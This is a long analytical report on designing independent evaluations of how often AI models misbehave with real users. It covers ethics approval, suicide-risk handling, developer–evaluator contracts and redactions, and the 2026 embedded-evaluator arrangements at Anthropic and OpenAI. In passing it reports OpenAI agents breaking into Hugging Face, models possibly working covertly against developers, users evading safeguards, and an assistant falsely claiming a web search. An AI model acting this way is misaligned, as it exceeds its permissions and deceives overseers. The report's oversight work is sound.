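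Log studies would still be possible under this standard, although some researchers argue that it would rule them out and leave users less safe. Researchers can ask a board for a waiver, which means admitting that nobody asked users for consent and explaining why that is acceptable. The terms still matter, because a study that contradicts them would break a promise, but they can't replace the board's judgement. A live experiment that might harm someone needs real consent, even if this makes the sample smaller and less typical.

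### When a log shows a person in danger

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, an assistant with five million weekly users would have 7,500 such users every week. The clinicians in case (b) will almost certainly read about some of them.

The Common Rule doesn't specify what researchers must do when they find someone in danger. Clinicians may have professional or legal duties to act, and some must report child abuse. The developer may also have duties. Wrigley and Hanson, in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, explain that a growing number of US states require providers of companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to help. These laws often require "evidence-based" detection, although no method is consistently accurate outside a clinic.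 Language models often recognise direct statements about self-harm but miss subtler ones. A clinician working on the study may therefore notice a danger that the developer's systems missed.

It would be indefensible for a clinician to read a user's plan to take a life next week and do nothing. The strongest argument against intervening is that it can hurt people. A false alarm might send armed police to someone's home, and users who learn that strangers read their chats may stop confiding in the assistant. The conversation may also be months old. A narrow rule deals with most of these objections: the reader reports only a specific and apparently imminent threat to life, and the first response is a supportive message in the app, not a call to the police.

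The developer's ordinary safety team should send that message, because it can already reach users and the researchers should never learn who they are. Before the clinicians start, the team should also run its usual crisis checks on the sample, so that no one in crisis has to wait for a clinician to read their chat. Using only chats too old for intervention to help would simplify the study, but if the partners do this, they should tell the board and show that it doesn't weaken the measurement.

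The study may lose its exemption under this plan, because the exemption depends on not contacting subjects. The partners could argue that the safety team is not part of the research. Asking for full review and a waiver is safer than designing the study so that nobody can help the subjects.

### Minors, relatives and groups

The federal rules in the eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* still have a separate part for children, Subpart D, which normally requires a parent's permission and, where the child is old enough, the child's agreement. The secondary-research exemption also covers children's data, so an exempt log study could include teenagers without asking their parents. The exemption for harmless behavioural experiments doesn't apply to research with children. For case (b), the board should decide openly whether to include minors, because leaving the decision to the sampling software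 would hide it.

Boards also tend to overlook people whom users mention. If a user names his sister and describes her suicide attempt, the researchers hold identifiable private information about her, so she may be a human subject too. In 2000, federal regulators suspended research at Virginia Commonwealth University after a man complained that a survey sent to his daughter had asked about his health. The partners should therefore cover relatives in the request for a waiver.

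Harm to groups is harder to raise, because the rule protects individuals and boards are not supposed to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the findings. Suppose the study reports that users who write in one language mention suicide twice as often as others. The number identifies nobody, but an employer or insurer could use it against everyone who speaks that language. The difference might also arise because the grader misreads the language. The partners should check the grader separately in each language and, before publication, seek comments from people in any group they plan to name. The Zurich study harmed a community in another way, because it gave members reason to doubt that they were arguing with people.

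### The people who read the chats

An IRB's criteria concern research subjects, so a board may approve a study without discussing the staff who read its material, even though reading it can harm them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

Suppose the grader flags 200 of the 4,700 conversations in case (b), and two clinicians each read those and 400 it did not flag. At ten minutes a conversation, each would spend 100 hours reading about suicide. With a limit of two hours a day, that takes 50 working days. The partners should plan for this instead of asking readers to finish in three weeks. Readers also need paid counselling, someone to talk to on the same day, and the right to stop without giving a reason. Supervisors shouldn't give the work to students who depend on them for a degree.

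### What an application for case (b) should contain

1. **The question and the design.** The partners want the share of bad answers among conversations that mention suicide. They should explain why a log study can answer this and why they are not proposing a live experiment.
2. **The numbers, including the amount of reading.** Software searches about 2.4 million conversations to find 4,700. If the clinicians find no bad answers among the 400 unflagged conversations, the rule of three still allows for about 31 among the other 4,100 unflagged ones. That is a third of the 94 bad answers the partners expect in total, so the board may prefer more reading and better precision, or less reading and less intrusion.
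3. **Everyone's role.** The application should name who holds the key, who sees text, who sees only labels, and which institutions are engaged. It should ask one board to cover all the partners, including the developer.
4. **The request for a waiver.** The partners should answer each of the five conditions separately, attach the privacy policies in force when users wrote the chats, and list anything in them that a user could read as a promise against human review.
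5. **The plan for danger.** This should define an imminent threat, give a deadline for reporting it, such as one hour, and name the person on call at the developer. It should also say what happens in countries where the developer has no crisis service to recommend.
6. **Minors and relatives.** The partners should say whether they include accounts of people under 18, how reliable the age information is, and how software will remove details about other people.
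7. **Protection against disclosure.** For sensitive health research, the partners can ask the US National Institutes of Health for a Certificate of Confidentiality, which protects researchers from having to hand over identifying information in court. It covers the research records, but perhaps not the original chats on the developer's servers.
8. **The readers.** The application should state their qualifications, daily limits and support, and what they must do if they recognise someone.
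9. **The reporting of results.** The partners should list in advance which groups they will compare, and explain how they will avoid publishing methods of suicide or quotations that a search engine could trace.
10. **Changes and stopping.** A new grader, a larger sample or another reader needs the board's approval first. The reading should stop at once after a leak, or if the safety team misses the deadline for responding to a threat.

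Under the rule, a board needs at least five members, including one from outside the institution and one whose main interests are not scientific. It can also invite nonvoting experts. Few boards will have a member who knows both suicide prevention and chatbot logs, so the partners should suggest one independent expert in each. The partners should also bring a few invented conversations to the meeting, with the grader's labels attached, so the members can see what a reader would see.

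## The agreement between developer and evaluator, and who oversees it

An ethics board protects the people in the conversations, but it has no say over whether the developer can suppress an unwelcome result. The partners need a contract that settles this before anyone knows the result. The developer has more bargaining power because it can withdraw and keep its records, while the university and the nonprofit can't do the study without those records.

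### Independence by permission in the 2020 election study

In 2020 Facebook let 17 outside academics join its researchers to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political views during the US presidential election. The written terms were good. The team registered its analyses in advance, the academics took no pay from the company, and the lead academic authors had the final say over the papers. Facebook could object to a passage on privacy or legal grounds, but not because it disliked a finding.

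The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Science* in 2023, he wrote that the research was rigorous, but he called the academics' position "independence by permission" and advised against using the arrangement as a model. Facebook's staff handled the raw data, so the academics relied on the company's researchers to tell them what data existed before they could request it.

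In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out a further problem, also in *Science*. Facebook had made emergency changes to its usual news feed during an experiment comparing that feed with a chronological one. The researchers estimated that the share of misinformation in the usual feed fell by at least 24%, so it may have looked better than it normally was.

The contract for the hypothetical study should therefore let the evaluator's engineer inspect the catalogue of stored data and require the developer to supply the dated list of product changes. The study also needs an observer who can step in while it is running, unlike Wagner, who could only describe the problems afterwards.

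### How a bad clause shows in the final report

Readers rarely see the contract, but a bad clause often leaves traces in the published report.

| Clause | What the partners should ask for | How a bad clause shows |
|---|---|---|
| The question | The evaluator defines the failure, and the developer may only comment. | The title promises a safety assessment, but the report covers one narrow failure. |
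| The sample | The evaluator draws it at random from a full index of eligible conversations. | The report gives the size of the sample but not how many conversations were eligible. |
| Raw data | Readers from outside the developer check flagged and unflagged conversations. | The misbehaviour rate comes without an error rate for the grader. |
| Redaction | The contract has a short list of grounds and a deadline. | Conclusions lack numbers, or "a small number" replaces a count. |
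| Publication | The evaluator publishes without approval and describes what is missing. | The report appears after the developer has replaced the model, or never mentions redactions. |
| Funding | The developer pays in advance, whatever the result. | The funding statement is missing or leaves out free use of the developer's models. |
| Conflicts of interest | The evaluator has no other significant business with the developer. | A firm that sells the developer's products declares no interests. |
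| Staff | Employees may talk to the evaluator in private without fear of punishment. | Every account of an event comes from a manager, and nobody disagrees. |
| Security | The duties protect named kinds of information for a fixed time. | The evaluator doesn't state which records it was unable to see. |
| Incidents | Each side reports leaks and data faults within a day. | The report describes a smooth study, and a fault from the same months emerges later. |
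| Withdrawal | The evaluator may publish what it has if the developer pulls out. | No report appears. Only the public registration reveals that a study began. |

Most of these signs can have an innocent explanation, and an honest evaluator can disclose a weak clause in its agreement. METR (2025) did so after reviewing how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, for dangerous uses. METR began its summary by saying that a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval of the text, so readers know that OpenAI could have removed anything from it. METR also said that the scope was intentionally narrow.

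The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has tried to set a minimum for such agreements with a standard called AEF-1. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard requires enough technical access to assess the characteristics under study. This requirement is demanding when the evaluator is measuring a misbehaviour rate, because access to the model alone can't establish how often it fails with real users. But AEF-1 doesn't specify what kind of access each case needs, so a developer could argue that a table of counts is enough. The partners should cite the standard and attach their own list of records.

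The developer and evaluator should also agree on how much time the evaluator will have. Charnock and colleagues note that two evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues' three-level scale of access covers time as well as access to the model and to information about it. However, the scale is meant for tests of dangerous capabilities and doesn't grade access to user conversations.

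### What Anthropic and METR agreed in October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI made a similar promise days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two unnamed sources who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control in negotiations on 5 October. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

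The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The ban seems reasonable, but employees will probably say less with a manager's observer in the room.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the evaluators it already knew had control over their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information and wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under such a clause, the difference between redaction and approval depends on who decides what is confidential.

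On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its own arrangement the next day. The broadcaster CNA, carrying a Reuters story, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
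| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may publicly challenge this | None announced |
| Third | Close to an employee's | No approval needed, and METR may publicly challenge redactions | METR |

The six METR employees have access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk teams, as well as company hardware and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, though it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

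UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. This is welcome but falls short of the guaranteed private interviews METR had asked for. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing inspectors in large banks. The comparison is generous, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, whereas a bank can't remove its inspectors.

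METR may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, an earlier version of the story, instead lists customer data among the things Anthropic may redact. Both versions could be right if METR may not look for customer data but sometimes comes across fragments in other records. Either way, METR can't sample user conversations, so it can't measure how often Claude misbehaves in them.

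### The November report as a test of redaction

On 5 November METR published a report that Anthropic, which was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, had reason to dislike. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that much of the acceleration came from the use of AI. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR had studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff.

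METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR complained that the public now had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, publicly defended the decision. He conceded that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, many of which matched his, and that Anthropic was still weighing the tradeoff.

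The roadmap argument is serious, because in this case publishing evidence of the danger could help to cause it. But Anthropic also had a commercial interest in making the same redactions, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a given page was removed for safety or for profit. Anthropic made that decision itself. A neutral reader with access to the full text could have judged how much needed to be redacted.

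The result is encouraging for an evaluator's right to publish, because METR announced an unfavourable conclusion and publicly objected to the redactions, and Anthropic didn't prevent either. But it is a poor result for others who want to check an evaluator's work. McCandlish also says the project began well before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it, so the report doesn't test the narrow redaction categories that Anthropic announced in October.

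METR had been more open about its evidence earlier in the year. In May, METR (2026) published its judgement that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the nonpublic material behind its conclusions, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR also tried to mark each place where such material had influenced its view, which lets readers separate the claims they can check from those they have to take on trust.

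Neither of Anthropic's reasons would justify hiding a misbehaviour rate. Knowing how often an assistant falsely claims to have searched the web doesn't help a competitor build a better one. The partners can therefore agree on a short list of grounds for redaction:

- details that could identify a user or someone the user mentions
- methods of suicide and other dangerous instructions
- a way around the model's safeguards that still works
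- legally privileged material
- trade secrets on a list that the developer supplies before the study starts

The developer should have ten working days to request redactions, with a written reason for each passage, and should lose the right if it misses the deadline. Redactions of text about safeguards should expire after 90 days, a common deadline for publishing software vulnerabilities. The developer should never be able to redact the main count, the number of conversations, or the grader's error rates.

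### Who pays the evaluator, and what else it sells

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already had a joint business group, under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

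The objection holds even if everyone at Faculty is honest. If Accenture stands to earn more from selling services built on Claude than from assessing Claude, a harsh report could threaten the larger business. Accenture's practical advantage is that a large firm can supply people quickly. CNBC (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it will fund Accenture's work directly because the matter is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture may do useful technical work for Anthropic, but the university and the nonprofit shouldn't accept an independent evaluator that has the same ties to Anthropic.

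METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but according to its *Featured Research*, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, which are credits for running their models. This makes METR less dependent on developers than payment would, and it hasn't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR the highest tier of access five months after METR's unfavourable review in May. A new evaluator without METR's donors and reputation might not get the same treatment.

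Concern about losing developers' cooperation has influenced even METR's reporting. With the nonprofit Redwood Research, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in July 2026. The two groups said they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They also said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admitted, The Indian Express reports, that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

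A right to publish can't remove that worry, but advance payment and a fixed term at least protect the current study. In the invented study, the developer should pay its share into an account that the university's research office manages. The partners should also agree on any follow-up study before they see the first result.

### Staff who talk to evaluators, and the OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident.

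In a statement quoted in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports an allegation that they passed confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation, but does not identify the material or the organisation.

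The researchers give a different account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak says a manager told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says talking to METR was his job, and believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

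Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence, though an employer may have good reasons to keep such evidence private. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone can break a rule about documents and still be fired mainly for being inconvenient. Either way, the effect on other staff is bad. Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Evaluators who get only guarded answers won't learn which records to ask for, which leaves them in the same position as the academics at Facebook.

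The evaluators' minimum conditions, which more than 200 researchers have signed, include protection from retaliation. To provide this in the invented study, the developer should give its staff a written list of the subjects and records they may discuss with the evaluator. Staff should share documents through a folder that logs who sent what, to prevent later disputes. Before disciplining anyone over contact with the evaluator, the developer should give the chair of the oversight body its reasons in writing and in confidence. These protections would not cover an employee who sold secrets to a competitor.

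### What OpenAI agreed in November

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. It promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length:

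- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for desired results. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR are still negotiating a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
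- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, with a longer follow-up planned for early 2027.
- **Goodfire** is studying the models' internal workings, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. It will also publish some of what it learns.

Apollo has published the most detailed conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even when it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are looser than those in Anthropic's agreement with METR, because "confidential information" could cover far more than the few categories defined in that agreement.

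Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This restriction keeps rumours out of the report, but asking for confirmation tells OpenAI what someone has said, and in a small team the source may be easy to guess. Evaluators working under such a clause should first look for a document that establishes the information, and ask for confirmation only as a last resort.

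Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the evaluators' teams and choose which of its employees the evaluators speak to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection rests on published terms. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the agreements but notes that the evaluators cannot see OpenAI's internal messages, and that none of the four is checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

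Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. The three dismissed researchers consider the November agreements a retreat from that promise. On the published terms they are right, because the agreements limit evaluators to selected models and approved colleagues, and employees don't work under those limits. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so later ones may go further.

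### Why no evaluator has both deep access and user traffic

None of the arrangements announced by late November 2026 gives an evaluator both deep access to a company and a sample of its users' conversations. METR can't use customer data at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the evaluators' assignments cover training, testing and internal use. The training data may include old consumer chats, but those aren't a random sample of what people are asking now. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers gave them grouped results from user traffic, but no view inside the company.

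The main reason is probably that a developer can waive its own confidentiality but not its users' privacy. The partners therefore can't just copy METR's agreement and add a clause about conversations. They also need the legal grounds, the reading room and the ethics approval.

The gap affects the quality of the evidence. An embedded evaluator might hear from an engineer that a software fault had deleted a week of tool records, but be unable to count the false claims that remained. Researchers who see only grouped results could count those claims without learning about the fault. In the invented study, one of the nonprofit's engineers should have an employee's access to the logging system's documentation and staff, but not to the conversations. A developer could grant this much more easily than full employee access, and it would have helped with the main problem Wagner saw at Facebook.

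### Security, incidents and withdrawal

Developers reasonably fear leaks, so an evaluator with good security can bargain for more access. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename. Only the people evaluating a model can see its output. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and records of which files people opened. A small nonprofit can adopt most of these measures, although they take staff time.

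Strict confidentiality can hinder honest reporting. METR warns its staff that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information. But readers of a safety study need to know which records the evaluator couldn't see, so the contract should allow the evaluator to publish a list of them. The developer and evaluator should agree on the wording of that list before the analysis starts.

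Evaluators have security incidents too. METR discloses in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds user conversations should report a suspected leak to the developer within 24 hours, because under the GDPR a controller normally has only 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority.

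The developer should have to report faults in its records just as quickly. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps. Under the original plan, they would have worked from incomplete evidence.

A developer that can end the study at any time and keep all the results can suppress findings even without a right to redact them. The contract should let the developer withdraw freely until the evaluator has drawn the sample. If the developer withdraws after that, the evaluator should be able to publish the counts it already has and state who ended the study and the reason they gave. An evaluator that resigns because it can't do honest work should have the same right to publish.

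### An oversight body for the invented study

The three partners will disagree about redactions and missing data, and a court is too slow and expensive to settle these disputes. They should set up a small oversight body before the developer draws any data. This body would protect the integrity of the finding, while the ethics board would remain responsible for the users and could still stop the reading of conversations.

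**Members.** Five people are enough to oversee the agreement: a chair who has settled disputes (a retired judge, for example), a statistician, a clinician who works in suicide prevention, an engineer who knows large logging systems, and someone who speaks for users. A national academy or similar institution should appoint them. Each partner could reject two candidates but appoint none. Nobody who has worked for the developer or owned its shares in the past three years should be eligible. The members would receive a fixed fee from the university's account, and no partner could remove them alone.

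**Powers.** The body needs to be able to do five things:

1. Read the contract, the full draft report and the log of the reading room, under a duty of confidentiality.
2. Decide disputes about redactions within ten working days. If it upholds a redaction, it publishes a sentence on whether the missing text would change a reader's view of the conclusion.
3. Order checks of the data, such as the comparison with daily conversation totals.
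4. Approve or refuse changes to the registered protocol.
5. Add a statement to the final report that no partner may edit.

The developer will resist binding decisions on redactions more than anything else, because outsiders would be ruling on its trade secrets. If it refuses, the partners could settle for a body that publishes non-binding opinions. That would still be much better than the November report, where readers had only METR's complaint and McCandlish's reply. With a published opinion from someone who had read all 100 pages, they would have known whether the redactions were excessive.

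**Stopping rules.** The partners should write down the conditions for stopping the study before they see any results, so that nobody can accuse the body of stopping it because of a particular finding.

- If the sample index differs from the independent daily totals by more than 1% and the developer can't explain the gap, the analysis pauses.
- If the grader catches fewer than 40 of the 50 invented failures that the evaluator has planted, the partners don't publish a rate until they have fixed the grader. Even a score of 40 leaves considerable doubt, since the grader's true recall on such failures could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%.
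- If the developer changes the assistant's instructions during the sampling period, the partners report the conversations before and after the change separately.
- If the developer punishes an employee for permitted contact with the evaluator, the body may suspend the study and say so publicly.

Case (b), on bad answers to users who mention suicide, also needs a rule for early warnings. The partners guessed that 2% of the relevant answers would be bad, so they would expect about ten bad answers in the first 500 randomly ordered conversations. If the guess is right, the chance of finding 20 or more is about 0.3%. If the body finds 20, it should tell the developer's safety team at once instead of waiting for publication. It should report even a single answer that describes a method of suicide to the team on the same day. Early warnings don't spoil the measurement, because a repair can't change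 the sampled conversations, which have already taken place. If the developer hasn't acted within 14 days, the body should be free to inform a regulator.

**Complaints.** Users, relatives, employees and readers of flagged chats should be able to write to the body's secretary at an address whose mail the developer can't read. The secretary would acknowledge a complaint within five working days, and the body would answer within 30 days. A user may ask whether the study included their conversations. While the random account codes still exist, the developer can check this and reply directly, so the body never learns which chats are theirs. The body should remind people in Europe that they can also complain to their data protection authority. Complaints about the body itself would go to the institution that appointed it.

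The university and the nonprofit will probably have to give up some of these terms. They could accept a slower redaction process or a smaller oversight body and still produce a useful evaluation. They should refuse the agreement if the developer won't let them publish the main count, whatever it turns out to be, or won't let them tell readers what is missing.

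## One study from proposal to publication: outside research on Claude conversations in 2026

The closest precedent for the invented study is a pilot that Anthropic ran in 2026. Three outside teams, from METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, investigated their own questions about conversations with Claude. They used Anthropic Insights and saw only grouped results. None set out to measure how often Claude misbehaves, but they went through most of the steps such a study would need.

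### From first contact to publication

The partnerships began in February 2026. Anthropic chose teams with expertise it lacked, but also teams it already knew and trusted to handle the problems of a pilot. That was a practical way to start, but readers would have more confidence in a safety evaluator chosen through an open call or by someone other than the developer.

The work then went through these steps:

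1. **Primer and agreement.** Anthropic wrote a guide to the tool and drafted a collaboration agreement with each team.
2. **Proposal.** Each team submitted its research questions and a configuration, meaning the full set of questions and settings for the tool. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped to put the questions into a form the tool could run, and assessed the legal risk.
3. **Trial run.** Anthropic ran each configuration on WildChat, where the researchers could compare Claude's answers with the text. They then had a last chance to revise their questions.
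4. **Legal and privacy review.** Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff applied the standards they use for the company's own research.
5. **Full run.** Anthropic drew a separate sample of about 250,000 conversations for each team, from a fixed period in April and May.
6. **Manual review.** Anthropic's staff read the description of every group before they shared the results.
7. **Analysis.** The teams had about 60 days to produce a first write-up.
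8. **Accuracy review.** Anthropic checked how the write-ups described the method and the data, and asked for some corrections.
9. **Publication.** Anthropic announced early results from all three teams in August and released the grouped data.

Anthropic also expected the trial run to expose any researcher who had written a question to extract private details, because the company would first see what the question produced on public data.

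The agreements let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. Anthropic had no other say in the content, and the teams could publish findings inconvenient for the company. The partners in the invented study could copy most of these terms, but they should define "confidential information", which the published account of the pilot doesn't do.

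The Societal Impacts team made the final decision on which data to share. It was a better choice than the press office because its members are researchers with an interest in good research. But they also ran the project and work for the developer, and an outside team that disagreed with them had no neutral body to appeal to.

Anthropic paid for all the full runs and, where necessary, for the teams' use of Claude in the trial runs. The Stanford team also had a seed grant from the university's institute for human-centred AI.

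The samples covered consumers on the Free, Pro and Max plans and left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and included only people who had opted in to letting Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic mentions no such condition for the two samples of ordinary chats. The partners should state the opt-in rule for every sample, because it affects the legal grounds for using the data and which users the results describe.

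### What Anthropic removed

| Team | Sample | Groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those groups | Full write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai chats | 1.9% | 4.28% | Paper dated November 2026 |
| Oxford | Claude.ai chats | 3.33%, plus one whole question | 3.85% | Anthropic's page still listed it as unfinished in early December |
| METR | Claude Code sessions | 1.8% | 2.96% | Anthropic's page still listed it as unfinished in early December |

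The percentages cover answers to open-ended questions. Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse, but redacted those that explained how users had got around its safeguards, giving the researchers a brief reason each time. This rule is reasonable for research on how people use AI, but in a safety evaluation, a user who gets around a safeguard has found a failure of the model. The developer can withhold the description of the method and still release the number of conversations.

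Anthropic's removal of an entire question from Oxford's results is a more difficult case. Anthropic strongly suspected that poor wording had led Claude to produce misleading descriptions, and it left the question out of the 3.33%. It may well have been right, but it could not be sure because nobody had read the underlying conversations, and it has not published the question. A developer with this power could also withdraw a question because the answers made its model look bad. In the invented study, the evaluator should receive suspect results with a warning, and the oversight body should settle any dispute about publishing them.

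Stanford's account of the removals doesn't match Anthropic's. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations for breaking its usage policies, and that all their statistics exclude them. Anthropic says it edited the results rather than deleting conversations, and that it kept most of the misuse.

The difference would matter a great deal in case (b), on bad answers to users who mention suicide. Deleting conversations that break the rules would remove many in which a user pressed for dangerous information, making the misbehaviour rate look lower than it was. The sample size fits Anthropic's version better, since Stanford's results cover 249,834 conversations and removing 4.28% from 250,000 would have left about 239,000. But Anthropic may have started with a larger sample, and its accuracy review evidently didn't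 resolve the discrepancy.

### Stanford's findings and their denominators

Shao and colleagues asked what work people bring to Claude, how much control they keep and where the collaboration breaks down. Claude assigned each task one of four levels according to how hard the outcome would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage an error could do. A private note is "ephemeral" and a regulatory filing is "high stakes". The team reports that 56% of tasks were "consequential" or higher. Legal and financial guidance had the most serious tasks, with about 24% of its conversations at the top level.

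In 72% of the conversations that Claude could assess, the person led and Claude assisted. People reworked Claude's answers more often than they used them unchanged, and unchanged use fell from 21% for ephemeral tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. Almost half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, which the team defines broadly to include misunderstandings, wrong answers and vague requests. In 78.7% of those, the user actively tried to fix the problem.

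The meaning of the 56% figure changed as it was reported to the public. The figure covers only conversations with a task whose stakes Claude could assess. Because 34% of the sample had no such task, it amounts to about 37% of all conversations. Yet Anthropic (2026) announced that over half of Claude conversations involved delegating consequential tasks. Benzinga (2026) repeated this and applied it to a combined sample of chats and Claude Code sessions, although the finding came from Stanford's sample of chats alone.

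Shao and colleagues make a similar mistake in their abstract, where they report active teaching in 67% of conversations. That percentage covers only the 175,000 conversations in which the user was trying to learn something, and the figure for the whole sample is 47%. An error like this would be serious in case (b), because the share of bad answers is hundreds of times as high among conversations that mention suicide as among all conversations. Anthropic had a right to check the researchers' descriptions for accuracy, and the evaluator in the invented study should have the same right over the developer's announcement.

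One of Stanford's conclusions is weaker than it looks, even with the right denominator. The team compared 19 countries and found that users in countries better prepared for AI asked Claude for explanations more often (r = 0.54, p = 0.018) and used its output directly less often (r = −0.46, p = 0.049). But the team tested three such correlations, and neither result is statistically significant after the usual correction for three tests, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017.

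### Early results from Oxford and METR

The Oxford team studied how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when Claude refused or disagreed, and were more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric. States such as frustration and enjoyment related to one another much as they did in a separate study of web browsing.

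These are associations, and the method could produce some of them by itself. Claude inferred both the user's mood and its own warmth from the same conversation, so if a friendly exchange leads it to rate both highly, the two will appear linked. Oxford could test this by having people label the mood in some public conversations without seeing the assistant's replies.

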